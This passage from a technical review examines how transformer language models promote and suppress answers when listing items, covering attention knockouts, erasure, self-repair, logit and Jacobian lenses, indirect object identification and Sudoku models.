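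When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a second working set for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These backup routes ended much later, at about layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use them in normal runs. Their search tried only a fraction of the possible sets, so there may be more.

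These results fit Yan and Jia's causal tracing, in which early MLPs matter at the subject. They also help explain why blocking a single word can't isolate its role. In half of Llama's minimal sets, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later positions before the subject's state was complete. In a list prompt, those later positions include the earlier answers, so "Beijing" may hold information that came from "China".

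Hochman and colleagues tested only facts with one-token answers and tracked one answer per fact. It is still an open question whether a model retrieves several answers to one question, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, through the same layers.

### What the model takes from earlier answers

At the second and third steps, attention to an earlier answer lowers that answer's logit in the late layers. For example, attention to "Beijing" lowers the logit for "Beijing". This links the negative readings from late attention to the listed word. The layer readings alone were not enough to make this link.

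The knockout also helps test whether MLPs suppress earlier answers. In late layers, the MLPs contribute less to Beijing when the last position can attend to "Beijing" than when it can't. At the third step, the same holds for both Beijing and Shanghai. So the drop in the MLPs' contribution depends on attention to the earlier answers, as Yan and Jia suspected. They describe the MLPs as amplifying attention's suppression, but a negative change may only mean weaker promotion. The safer conclusion is that the MLPs contribute less to an answer once attention has brought in the information that it is already in the list.

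The timing doesn't quite fit simple amplification, because the MLP changes turn negative at about layer 27, while the total attention reading for earlier answers turns negative at about layer 28. Attention to "Beijing" may start subtracting a little earlier, but attention to other words hides this in the total. Or the MLPs may respond to information that "Beijing" is in the list before attention's output lowers the logit for "Beijing". The averaged charts can't distinguish these explanations.

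Yan and Jia were surprised to find that earlier answers help to promote new ones as well as suppress repeats. At the second step, attending to "Beijing" makes the MLPs contribute more to Shanghai and Guangzhou. At the third step, attending to "Beijing" or "Shanghai" makes them contribute more to Guangzhou. This effect is smaller than the subject's.

Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses earlier computation, since it had already promoted all three cities when it was about to output "Beijing". But that promotion took place at the position just before "Beijing", and the knockout blocked "Beijing" itself. Their explanation therefore requires information about the other cities to move from the earlier position to "Beijing", and from there to the last position. A transformer can do this, but the experiment didn't test whether the model does.

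There are simpler explanations. "Beijing" may hold a copy of information about China, as the results on single facts suggest. The model may instead have learned from its training text that Beijing and Shanghai often appear together. Or the first answer may only show what sort of answer the list needs. If so, reading "Beijing" should promote city names in general, which the same experiment could test by tracking Tokyo or Paris.

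### What the last position takes from itself

When a head at the last position attends to that same position, it reads the information gathered there so far and adds a transformed version back to the residual stream.

From layer 28, this self-attention raises the logits of all three answers. The answer that the model is about to output rises the most, so Shanghai gains more than Beijing or Guangzhou at the second step. At about the same depth, attention to the word "Beijing" suppresses that answer by lowering its logit. Yan and Jia interpret the self-attention as combining the results of recall and suppression.

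When Yan and Jia stopped the last position from attending to itself, the late MLPs contributed more to all three answers and to the subject, with the largest increase for the answer due next. The same pattern appeared in their five-answer test. This suggests that self-attention does more than support the answers, since without that support the MLPs might be expected to promote them less.

Yan and Jia suggest that the MLPs compensate for the missing attention, which would be a form of self-repair. The last position keeps its own residual stream even when it can't attend to itself, so the MLPs still have information about the answers.

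Part of the apparent compensation could simply come from a change in the final scale, if Yan and Jia decoded each run with its own scale. Blocking self-attention removes some vectors from the stream, which could make the final state smaller and so inflate every reading. Suppose an MLP writes the same vector in both runs, with a raw score of 30 for Shanghai and 20 for Guangzhou. If the final scale falls from 10 to 8, Shanghai's reading rises from 3 to 3.75 and Guangzhou's from 2 to 2.5. Both readings rise, and the larger one rises more, much as Yan and Jia observed. Decoding both runs with the normal run's scale would remove this effect.

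### Whether the same heads promote and suppress

Late attention both raises and lowers answers, so the same heads might do both. When Yan and Jia sorted heads using their threshold of one standard deviation, promotion and suppression rates rose together at all three steps.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of a head's outputs alone could affect both rates. Suppose a head's logits for the subject and the three answers are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on the layer's average. The table compares a head with large outputs to one with small outputs.

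| Spread of the head's logits, relative to the layer's standard deviation | Chance that at least one of the four tokens counts as promoted | Chance that at least one counts as suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

These heads would lie along a rising diagonal on a chart of promotion against suppression, as the real heads roughly do. So the correlation could appear even if recall and suppression were completely separate.

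The thresholds are relative to the other heads, so a head can count as suppressing an answer while raising its logit. For example, if the heads in a layer add 1 to the logit for Beijing on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, any head that adds less than 0.5 counts as suppressing Beijing, including one that adds 0.3.

Most heads in Yan and Jia's chart have low rates of both promotion and suppression. Yan and Jia conclude that most heads contribute moderately to both tasks, but heads that contribute to neither would also have low rates. A more informative test would divide each head's logits by their usual size for that head and follow one city at a time. A head that raises Beijing's logit at the first step and lowers it at the second would be a good candidate for doing both tasks.

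### Would the model repeat itself?

If suppression prevents repeats, removing it should make the model more likely to list Beijing again. Yan and Jia don't report testing this. In the knockout experiments, they measured the outputs of the MLPs, not the model's next answer. In causal tracing, they measured the probability of the correct next answer, which can fall without Beijing becoming more likely.

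A first step would be to check whether the model repeats an answer under the existing knockout, but a repeat would be hard to interpret. Blocking attention to "Beijing" in every layer removes the late suppression of Beijing, but it also removes the promotion of Shanghai that comes from attending to "Beijing", and any signal that inhibition heads might use for steering. Any of these losses could cause a repeat.

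A narrower test would block attention to "Beijing" only from about layer 28, after most of the promotion has happened, and record the final logits of both cities. Blocking a different word in the same layers would show how much of the change comes from disrupting attention in general. Gao and Gao used a similar control for labels when they compared removing the heads they call brakes with removing random heads.

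Even then, if the model doesn't repeat itself without the suppression, the suppression may still be important. Suppose Shanghai has a final logit of 5 and Beijing has 2, after late attention to "Beijing" subtracted 5 from Beijing's logit. Without that subtraction, Beijing's logit would be 7 and the model would repeat "Beijing". But if the later MLPs responded by adding 3 less to Beijing's logit, it would reach only 4, and the model would still answer Shanghai.

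## Tests of the measuring methods

An experiment that removes a suppressing head can miss important suppression if later MLPs offset the loss. Researchers can also mistake other effects for suppression of repeats, because the decoded logit for Paris can rise and then fall for reasons unrelated to repetition. A later head may be clearing space in the residual stream, late layers may be lowering the logit of whichever token is ahead, or the decoding may be inaccurate in the middle layers. Studies have examined all these problems, though mostly in tasks other than listing.

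### Erasure

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented erasure in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. To follow a component's output through the model, they defined the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

Here b is the component's output, a is the residual stream at a later point, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A ratio of 1 means the output is still fully present, and 0 means none of it remains. For example, suppose a head writes (3, 4) and the stream is then (7, 1). The ratio is (21 + 4)/25, or 1. If a later head writes (−2.7, −3.6), the stream becomes (4.3, −2.6) and the ratio falls to 2.5/25, or 0.1.

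In 300 text samples, the output of one first-layer head, L0H2, stayed almost intact through the second layer. The third layer's attention then reduced the median ratio of remaining to original output to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91 percent of its output. To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information the heads copy, and the ratio stayed at 0.91.

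Erasure can look just like the suppression of a repeat. In an invented example, an early component adds 5 to the logit for Paris and later heads subtract 5.

| | Erasure, Paris not yet in the list | Erasure, Paris in the list | Repeat suppression, Paris not yet in the list | Repeat suppression, Paris in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early component | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Later heads | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
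| Net | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |

Once Paris is in the list, attribution shows two large effects that cancel out, whether the explanation is erasure or repeat suppression. The two explanations differ only at the first answer step, where erasure still removes the 5 logits and repeat suppression does not.

In GELU-4L, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution to the gap between the two leading tokens. Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which attribution is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top", and attribution assigned part of this preference to L0H2. But L0H2's attribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text. The head's output points partly towards "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. Four other heads with high attributions passed this test, since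 their contributions changed sharply. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental alignments cancel, and checking the result with activation patching.

Yan and Jia average over many subjects with different answers, which gives some protection against such accidents. In addition, late attention suppresses Beijing only after Beijing is in the list, so their result is unlikely to come from erasing something the model always writes.

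However, one form of erasure would pass the before-and-after test. Attention might copy the word "Beijing" to the last position, raising Beijing's logit, and later heads might clear the copy once other components have used it. Both changes would happen only when Beijing is in the list. To detect this, one can compare Beijing's final logit with its final logit in a matching prompt that lists Chengdu instead. Clearing the copy would return Beijing's logit to its level in the Chengdu prompt, while repeat suppression would push it below that level.

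### A brake on the leading token

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a more general kind of lowering in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They measured what each layer added to the logit of the model's top answer on 1,209 prompts about single facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Late MLP layers often lowered this logit. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted the answer, these MLP layers lowered the logit by less.

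The late MLPs therefore suppress the leading token by an amount that depends on how strongly earlier layers promote it. The prompts end before the answer appears, so this suppression can't be a response to repetition. McGrath and colleagues describe it as erasure or negative feedback and leave open whether it recalibrates the model's predictions.

Such a brake could lower Paris's score late in the network at the second answer step, but it couldn't prevent repeats by itself. Suppose the middle layers leave Paris at 7 and Marseille at 6, and the late MLPs subtract 4 from whichever city leads. Marseille then scores higher, which is correct at the second step. But Paris also leads at the first step, so the same brake would stop the model from starting with Paris. A weaker brake that subtracted only 0.5 would let Paris come first, but the model would then repeat it.

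The control follows the same candidate before and after the model gives it as an answer. Beijing leads at the first step in Yan and Jia's lists, and late attention doesn't subtract from it there. The comparison is imperfect because the MLPs promote Beijing more strongly at the second step, so suppression that grows with promotion would also be stronger there. A closer match would use two prompts that give Beijing the same lead before the late layers, with Beijing listed in only one of the prompts.

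The attention knockout is also evidence against a general brake on the leading answer. Blocking attention to "Beijing" removes the late attention that lowers it, so Beijing should be further ahead in the blocked run, and the brake should lower it more. Yan and Jia instead found that the late MLPs contributed more to Beijing when the last position couldn't attend to the word. The brake may still account for part of the drop in the MLPs' contribution, but it doesn't explain why that drop depends on attending to the earlier answer.

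### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues' main finding was that later layers can make up for a missing one. In one example, they removed the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then promoted the answer more strongly than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, and used a toy model to show how it differs from erasure:

y = x + f

Here x is the contribution of one component, f is the response of later components, and y is the result. In normal runs x equals u.

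| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | u | −u | 0 |
| Erasure, component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, normal run | u | 0 | u |
| Self-repair, component removed | 0 | u | u |

An ablation alone can't distinguish a component whose output never reaches the final result from an important one with a backup, because removing either one leaves that result unchanged.

When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored only about 70 percent of the lost logit. Part of this came from backup attention and part from late MLPs suppressing the logit less than usual. By layer 23 of 32, the reduced suppression accounted for almost all of the compensation.

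Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

self-repair = change in the final logit − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token but removing it lowers the final logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3 logits. Tests on several model families, including one of each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, found self-repair in many late heads. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the correct token's logit rose after the removal.

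Part of the repair comes from erasure. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit drops by only 0.3x. They traced much of this effect in the last MLP layer to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution on more than 40 percent of the tokens where that head mattered most. The neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active repairing neurons on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

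Removing a head often shrinks the final normalisation scale, which amplifies the remaining logits, so some repair happens without any head or neuron responding. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The scale shrank on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99 percent with its mean output, and on all of them with zeros. They estimate the role of normalisation at roughly 30 percent, but they describe this as a share of the head's contribution in one place and as a share of the repair in another, so it is only a rough guide.

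These effects matter for lists because promotion and suppression may depend on each other. In the earlier invented example, retrieval adds 7 to the logit for Paris at the second answer step and late suppression subtracts 6, leaving 1. If the suppressing heads respond to the promotion of Paris, removing the retrieval also removes the suppression, so the logit falls only from 1 to 0. The ablation then measures the retrieval's effect as 1 logit, although the retrieval added 7. Rushing and Nanda note that copy suppression partly explains the first known case of self-repair, in GPT-2 Small.

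When a suppressing head is ablated, later components can repair the loss by suppressing the repeated answer in its place. Researchers can measure this repair by running the ablation twice. In the first run, they hold all later components at their normal outputs to isolate the head's direct effect. In the second, they let those components respond. The difference between the runs is the repair, and the later components' contributions show where it came from.

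Some self-repair may only be a side effect of putting the model in an unnatural state. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding replacing a component's output with zeros, because zeros disturb the normalisation scale most. They also suggest patching only the path from one component to another. These precautions keep the model closer to states that occur in normal use.

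They also speculate that self-repair occurs because many layers may each correct some of the errors remaining in a draft answer held in the residual stream. If so, a later head would do a task whenever an earlier head had left it undone. In support, they found that adding some heads' own output to their input makes those heads contribute less, as if the output signalled that the task was complete. But some basic heads, such as those that copy repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups.

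### Whether the middle layers use the same coordinates

The logit lens can miss "Beijing" in a middle layer that represents it in a different direction from the output matrix. Suppose the middle layer stores Beijing as (1, 0), but the output matrix's row for Beijing is (0, 1). Without normalisation, the lens gives Beijing a logit of 0. If a later MLP then copies the first number into the second, the state becomes (1, 1) and the logit rises to 1. The later MLP would appear to have recalled the city, although it only copied information already present into the direction the output matrix uses.

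*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares models before and after further training, reports that the logit lens fails entirely on the BLOOM and OPT models.

Direct logit attribution is less vulnerable than the logit lens, because anything a middle layer writes in the direction of the row for Beijing enters the final sum unless a later component cancels it. But attribution misses anything that a layer writes in another form, so the MLPs in Yan and Jia's charts may start to promote Beijing earlier than the readings show. The readings of late suppression are more reliable, because it occurs close to the output.

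#### The tuned lens

The 2023 paper on the tuned lens addressed this problem by training a translator for each layer:

logits = U · Norm(A · h + b)

Here h is the layer's state, and training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the decoded prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output but less useful for studying the steps before it. At the second answer step, a middle layer's state might still favour Beijing but also contain the information that Beijing is already in the list. A tuned lens could use that information to predict Shanghai before any component had suppressed Beijing, which would hide the promotion of Beijing.

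Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this kind of skipping in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that the model answered "red" after the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the network. Another lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

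#### The Jacobian lens

That other lens was the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced. It measures how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's final state. For layer ℓ, this gives a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the state after that layer at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at position t′, which can be t or any later position. Each entry of the matrix gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the middle state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, and then decoded with

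logits = U · Norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the two-number example above, increasing the first number by 0.01 changes the final state by (0.01, 0.01). The J-lens therefore turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and detects Beijing, which the logit lens did not.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the other lenses on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Its directions also affected the model's answers. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

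The J-lens cannot directly replace the logit lens in a study of lists, because it averages over later positions and so measures what a state tends to make the model say now or later. At the first answer step, a high score for Guangzhou could mean that the middle layers are promoting it as the next token, or only that the model is likely to mention it soon. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a version limited to the current position, which would suit lists better. But a reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment pointed out that such versions only slightly outperform the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from including future tokens. The reviewer's team reproduced several main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but considered the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

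The averaging may also have an advantage. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues, with support from tests on a toy model, that the lens gives more weight to information whose effects are strong and consistent across positions and contexts. If later layers always erase what an earlier head writes, the average effect of that head's output should be close to zero, and the J-lens should show little of it. But suppression that occurs only when a city is already in a list would have little influence on the average, so the lens should still show Beijing's promotion before the late layers lower it. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

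The J-lens is also unreliable in the earliest and latest layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it works best from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network, and Barez and colleagues describe its later readings as collapsing towards the model's output. In a 32-layer model, the same range would run from about layer 12 to layer 29. Yan and Jia saw suppression begin at about layer 28, so the J-lens would be more useful for studying promotion than suppression. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, describes a variant, the R-Lens, that reads earlier layers more cleanly.

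#### How much the choice of lens matters

An independent attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2 small and medium gave poor results. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is broadly consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token, which they consider a feature. More damagingly, it also did worse than the logit lens on tokens further ahead, which it should be good at predicting. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the attempt didn't test whether the J-lens finds hidden intermediate concepts.

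The two lenses nearly agreed on a much larger model, DeepSeek V3. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied how the model adds two numbers it has to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, while it reads meaningless dots between the question and the answer. They compared the lenses on 244 questions that the model answered correctly, and looked for the layer and position where each lens most often ranked the right number first among all numbers.

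| Hidden value | Layer of best reading | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second fact | 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

Both lenses gave their best reading at the same layer and position for all three values. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so these readings come from the last fifth of the network, where Gurnee and colleagues would expect the lenses to agree. The comparison therefore supports using the logit lens to study late suppression, but it is weaker evidence about when promotion begins. Brauer and colleagues note that in the first two-thirds of this model, the J-lens raises all numbers together. A study of cities would need to check for the same problem by comparing cities with each other, not with the whole vocabulary.

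No study appears to have applied the J-lens to lists of answers or to the avoidance of repeats. In one of the two closest experiments, both by Gurnee and colleagues, the model read lists of 80 words, and a word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any layer within a range. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time. The first result resembles the promotion of many possible answers at once. But because a word had to reach the top 25 at only one layer, this measure would miss suppression in the last layers of the range.

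The other experiment used sentences that imply a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" between 38 and 54 percent of the model's depth barely affected its answers when it was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was asked for a different one. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. The model seems to need an active representation of France to avoid saying it. This fits promote-then-suppress, but it would also fit a mechanism that uses the representation to steer retrieval towards other countries.

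### Controls for a claim of suppression

The table lists the controls that would make a claim about lists secure, and whether Yan and Jia report them.

| Control | What it tests for | Reported by Yan and Jia |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the same candidate before and after it enters the list | Erasure of something the model always writes; a general brake | Yes, in averages |
| Change only the listed answer, and match the candidate's lead before the late layers | Effects of list length; a brake that grows with promotion | No |
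| Compare the candidate's final logit between those prompts | Clearing of a copied word | No |
| Block attention to the listed answer in the late layers only, and measure the final logits | Whether the lowering affects the next answer | No |
| Block an unrelated word, or remove random heads, in the same layers | General damage from the intervention | No |
| Repeat the intervention with later components and the normalisation held fixed | Self-repair and changes of scale | No |
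| Decode the middle layers with a second lens, limited to the current position | A mismatch of coordinates | No |
| Include lists in which the model repeats itself, and tasks that require a repeat | Lowering that occurs whether or not it is useful | No |

Steering also lowers the repeat's final logit, through weaker promotion in the middle layers, so a lower logit alone would not rule it out.

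## Controlled tasks in which an item must be avoided

When a model lists cities, steering is hard to tell from suppression because the model recalls its answers from training. Researchers have more control in tasks that fix in advance which item the model must avoid. For example, if the prompt contains every candidate, the model can retrieve an answer by attending to it and copying it. Steering then acts before the copying, by changing where the copying heads attend, and suppression acts after it.

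### The other name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the attention heads GPT-2 Small uses for it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time and scored it an average of 3.56 logits above the repeated name, or odds of about 35 to 1.

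Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and fed it only to chosen later components, so they could separate the head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. Three groups of heads do most of the work:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write information about its position.
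2. Inhibition heads act at the last position. They attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pass the information on to the next group.
3. Name-mover heads also act at the last position. They attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

Induction heads continue earlier patterns. If B followed A before, they make B more likely when A appears again. In this task, they provide another way, alongside the duplicate-token heads, to detect that "John" has already appeared.

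The inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' attention. An attention head compares a query vector q, computed at the current position, with a key vector k_j, computed at each position j that it can read:

weight on position j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / sum over all positions i of exp(q · k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The inhibition heads write to the last position before the name movers compute their queries there. This changes q so that the first "John" gets a lower score.

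As an invented example, suppose that a name mover can add at most 6 logits and that only the first mention of each name matters.

| | Mary | John |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score without inhibition | 2 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Added to the logit | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Attention score with inhibition | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Added to the logit | 5.3 | 0.7 |

The final logit for "John" is 4.6 lower than the logit for "Mary", although no component has subtracted anything from John's logit. Yan and Jia describe this kind of steering as the alternative to promote-then-suppress. When Wang and colleagues patched the inhibition heads' input to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

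The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. This caused at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference that they got from patching the inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8 percent of that drop. The inhibition signal therefore identifies the name to avoid more by its position than by the word itself. Position is enough to redirect attention, but lowering the logit for "John" requires information about which name it is.

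If the model relies on detecting duplicates, repeating both names should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then wrongly rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time. The error rate was only 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

GPT-2 Small also has a few heads that lower the logits of the names they attend to, and this kind of suppression matters more in a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same groups of heads in GPT-2 Medium. They also found a head in layer 19 that attends only to the second "John", lowers its logit, and has a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head. The main name movers are in layers 15 to 19, so most of the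 copying happens before this head acts. In the Pythia models examined in *Copying Before Suppression*, heads also attend to the second mention and help to lower the logit of the repeated name. The same task can therefore involve both steering and later suppression.

The account of GPT-2 Small explains the model's successes much better than its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. The reduced model gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5 percent of the sentences that the full model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. They then searched for heads to add back at particular positions, and 63 such additions raised the share of errors reproduced on new sentences from 14.2 to 75.1 percent. In one of these errors, the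 added heads changed the inhibition heads' output and the name movers' queries, and the model chose "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

### The missing object

With two names, the inhibition heads only have to distinguish between two positions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tests GPT-2 Small on longer lists with the Laundry List task. The prompt names several objects, then names all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. If the prompt names a pencil, a cup and a book, and then a cup and a pencil, the answer is "book". The task has 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

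GPT-2 Small got 64 percent right with three objects and about 51 percent with four, and did worse still on longer lists. The model was strongly biased towards the last object. The inhibition heads were very active and attended to all the repeated objects.

To find out how the inhibition heads affect the name movers, Merullo and colleagues examined the weights. An earlier head can change a later head's query only if it writes in directions that the later head reads. The composition score measures this overlap:

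CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

The matrix W₁ determines what the earlier head writes, the later head uses the matrix W₂ to compute its attention scores, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. When calculated for whole heads, the scores were too noisy to pick out pairs already known to interact. Merullo and colleagues then split each inhibition head's matrix into 64 components, each writing along a single direction. One component usually stood out, and in one head its score was five standard deviations above the average.

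They call these directions the inhibition channel and tested it on the two-name task. Removing the best component from a single inhibition head usually cut the name mover's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7 to 14 percent. They also replaced a head's whole output with points along its channel direction. Points at one end made the name mover avoid the first name, and points at the other end made it avoid the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. Swapping only the channel's contents between matching sentences removed 97.5 percent of the logit difference on average, but changed the chosen name in only 35 percent of cases.

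For longer lists, one direction could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three components together, trying 21 settings for each. In this three-dimensional space, each object had a region where the name mover attended to it most. The regions shrank as the list grew, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up.

Merullo and colleagues then set the three components to a point in the region for the missing object. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent with three objects. With eight objects it rose to about 51 percent, which the unaltered model reaches only with four objects. The intervention uses the position of the correct answer, so it isn't a practical fix. But the model can often copy the right object once its attention is redirected, which shows that it fails partly because it attends to the wrong one.

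The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary web text, especially in comma-separated lists, where they attend from a comma to the items before it. GPT-2 may therefore use steering when it writes lists. Yan and Jia's readings do not rule out steering in Llama and Mistral, alongside the late suppression they observed.

A model can detect a repeated word without avoiding it. In the Colored Objects task, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, for example, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The repeated word, "pencil", shows where to find the answer. In their earlier study, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium shares 25 of its 32 most important heads between this task and the name task. In the Colored Objects task, three other heads replace the inhibition heads and direct the name movers towards the right colour. With this mechanism, the model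 got only 49.6 percent right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

### Digits that would break the rules of Sudoku

In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each digit appears once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. A 5 can therefore appear nine times on the grid but only once in any row. A model that suppressed every digit it had already placed would fail, so a model has to suppress a digit only in cells whose row, column or box already contains it.

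Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step puzzle solutions. Each of its 729 main tokens places a particular digit in a particular cell, so every possible placement has its own logit. The model solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles.

Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution to measure what these heads add to the logits. If a column already contains a 5, a head that covers the column lowers the logit for 5 in all its cells. If the column has no 5, the same head raises those logits. Yan and Jia couldn't tell from their counts whether individual heads both promote and suppress answers, but this comparison follows the same digit when it is already in the column and when it isn't.

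Kniazev and Fijalkow then replaced three heads' outputs with their averages and measured the change in the logits of illegal placements. For each head, they also measured this change in a region of the same kind that the head doesn't specialise in, as a control.

| Head | Region it covers | Change in its own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
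| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing a head therefore weakens suppression only where that head applies it. This kind of test is missing for lists of cities. However, the table shows only changes in logits, not how often the model then made an illegal move.

Another intervention left the heads in place and changed the residual stream. When the model was about to place a digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the stream to encode that digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box. At the most sensitive layer, the digit's logit fell by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and the model almost always made a different move.

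The last layer then promotes the answer. When only one digit can go in a cell, that digit ranks first among the nine in 98.8 percent of cases before the final MLP acts. The final MLP contains 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit. They raise the logits of all nine digits in the cell almost equally, so the correct digit keeps its lead and the model becomes more likely to fill that cell next. Each neuron's output weights suggest that it adds about 3 logits, but replacing the active neuron or neurons with their averages lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4. The first figure is probably lower because it leaves out how strongly the neuron fires.

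Sudoku therefore involves direct suppression, but in a different order from Yan and Jia's lists. The middle layers separate legal digits from illegal ones, and the strong promotion comes at the end. Yan and Jia also saw the last few layers raise all the answers, after late attention had lowered the repeats. But Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report an earlier stage in which the model promotes digits already present.

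### When the repeat is correct

Some lists should repeat an item. Suppose Lucas will move to France or Germany early in life, or to Italy or France later. If asked where he will move, he could reasonably reply "France or Germany or Italy or France", because the two mentions of France stand for different plans. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) asked people to complete replies like this one. A control group saw a context that only listed the three countries and then mentioned France again.

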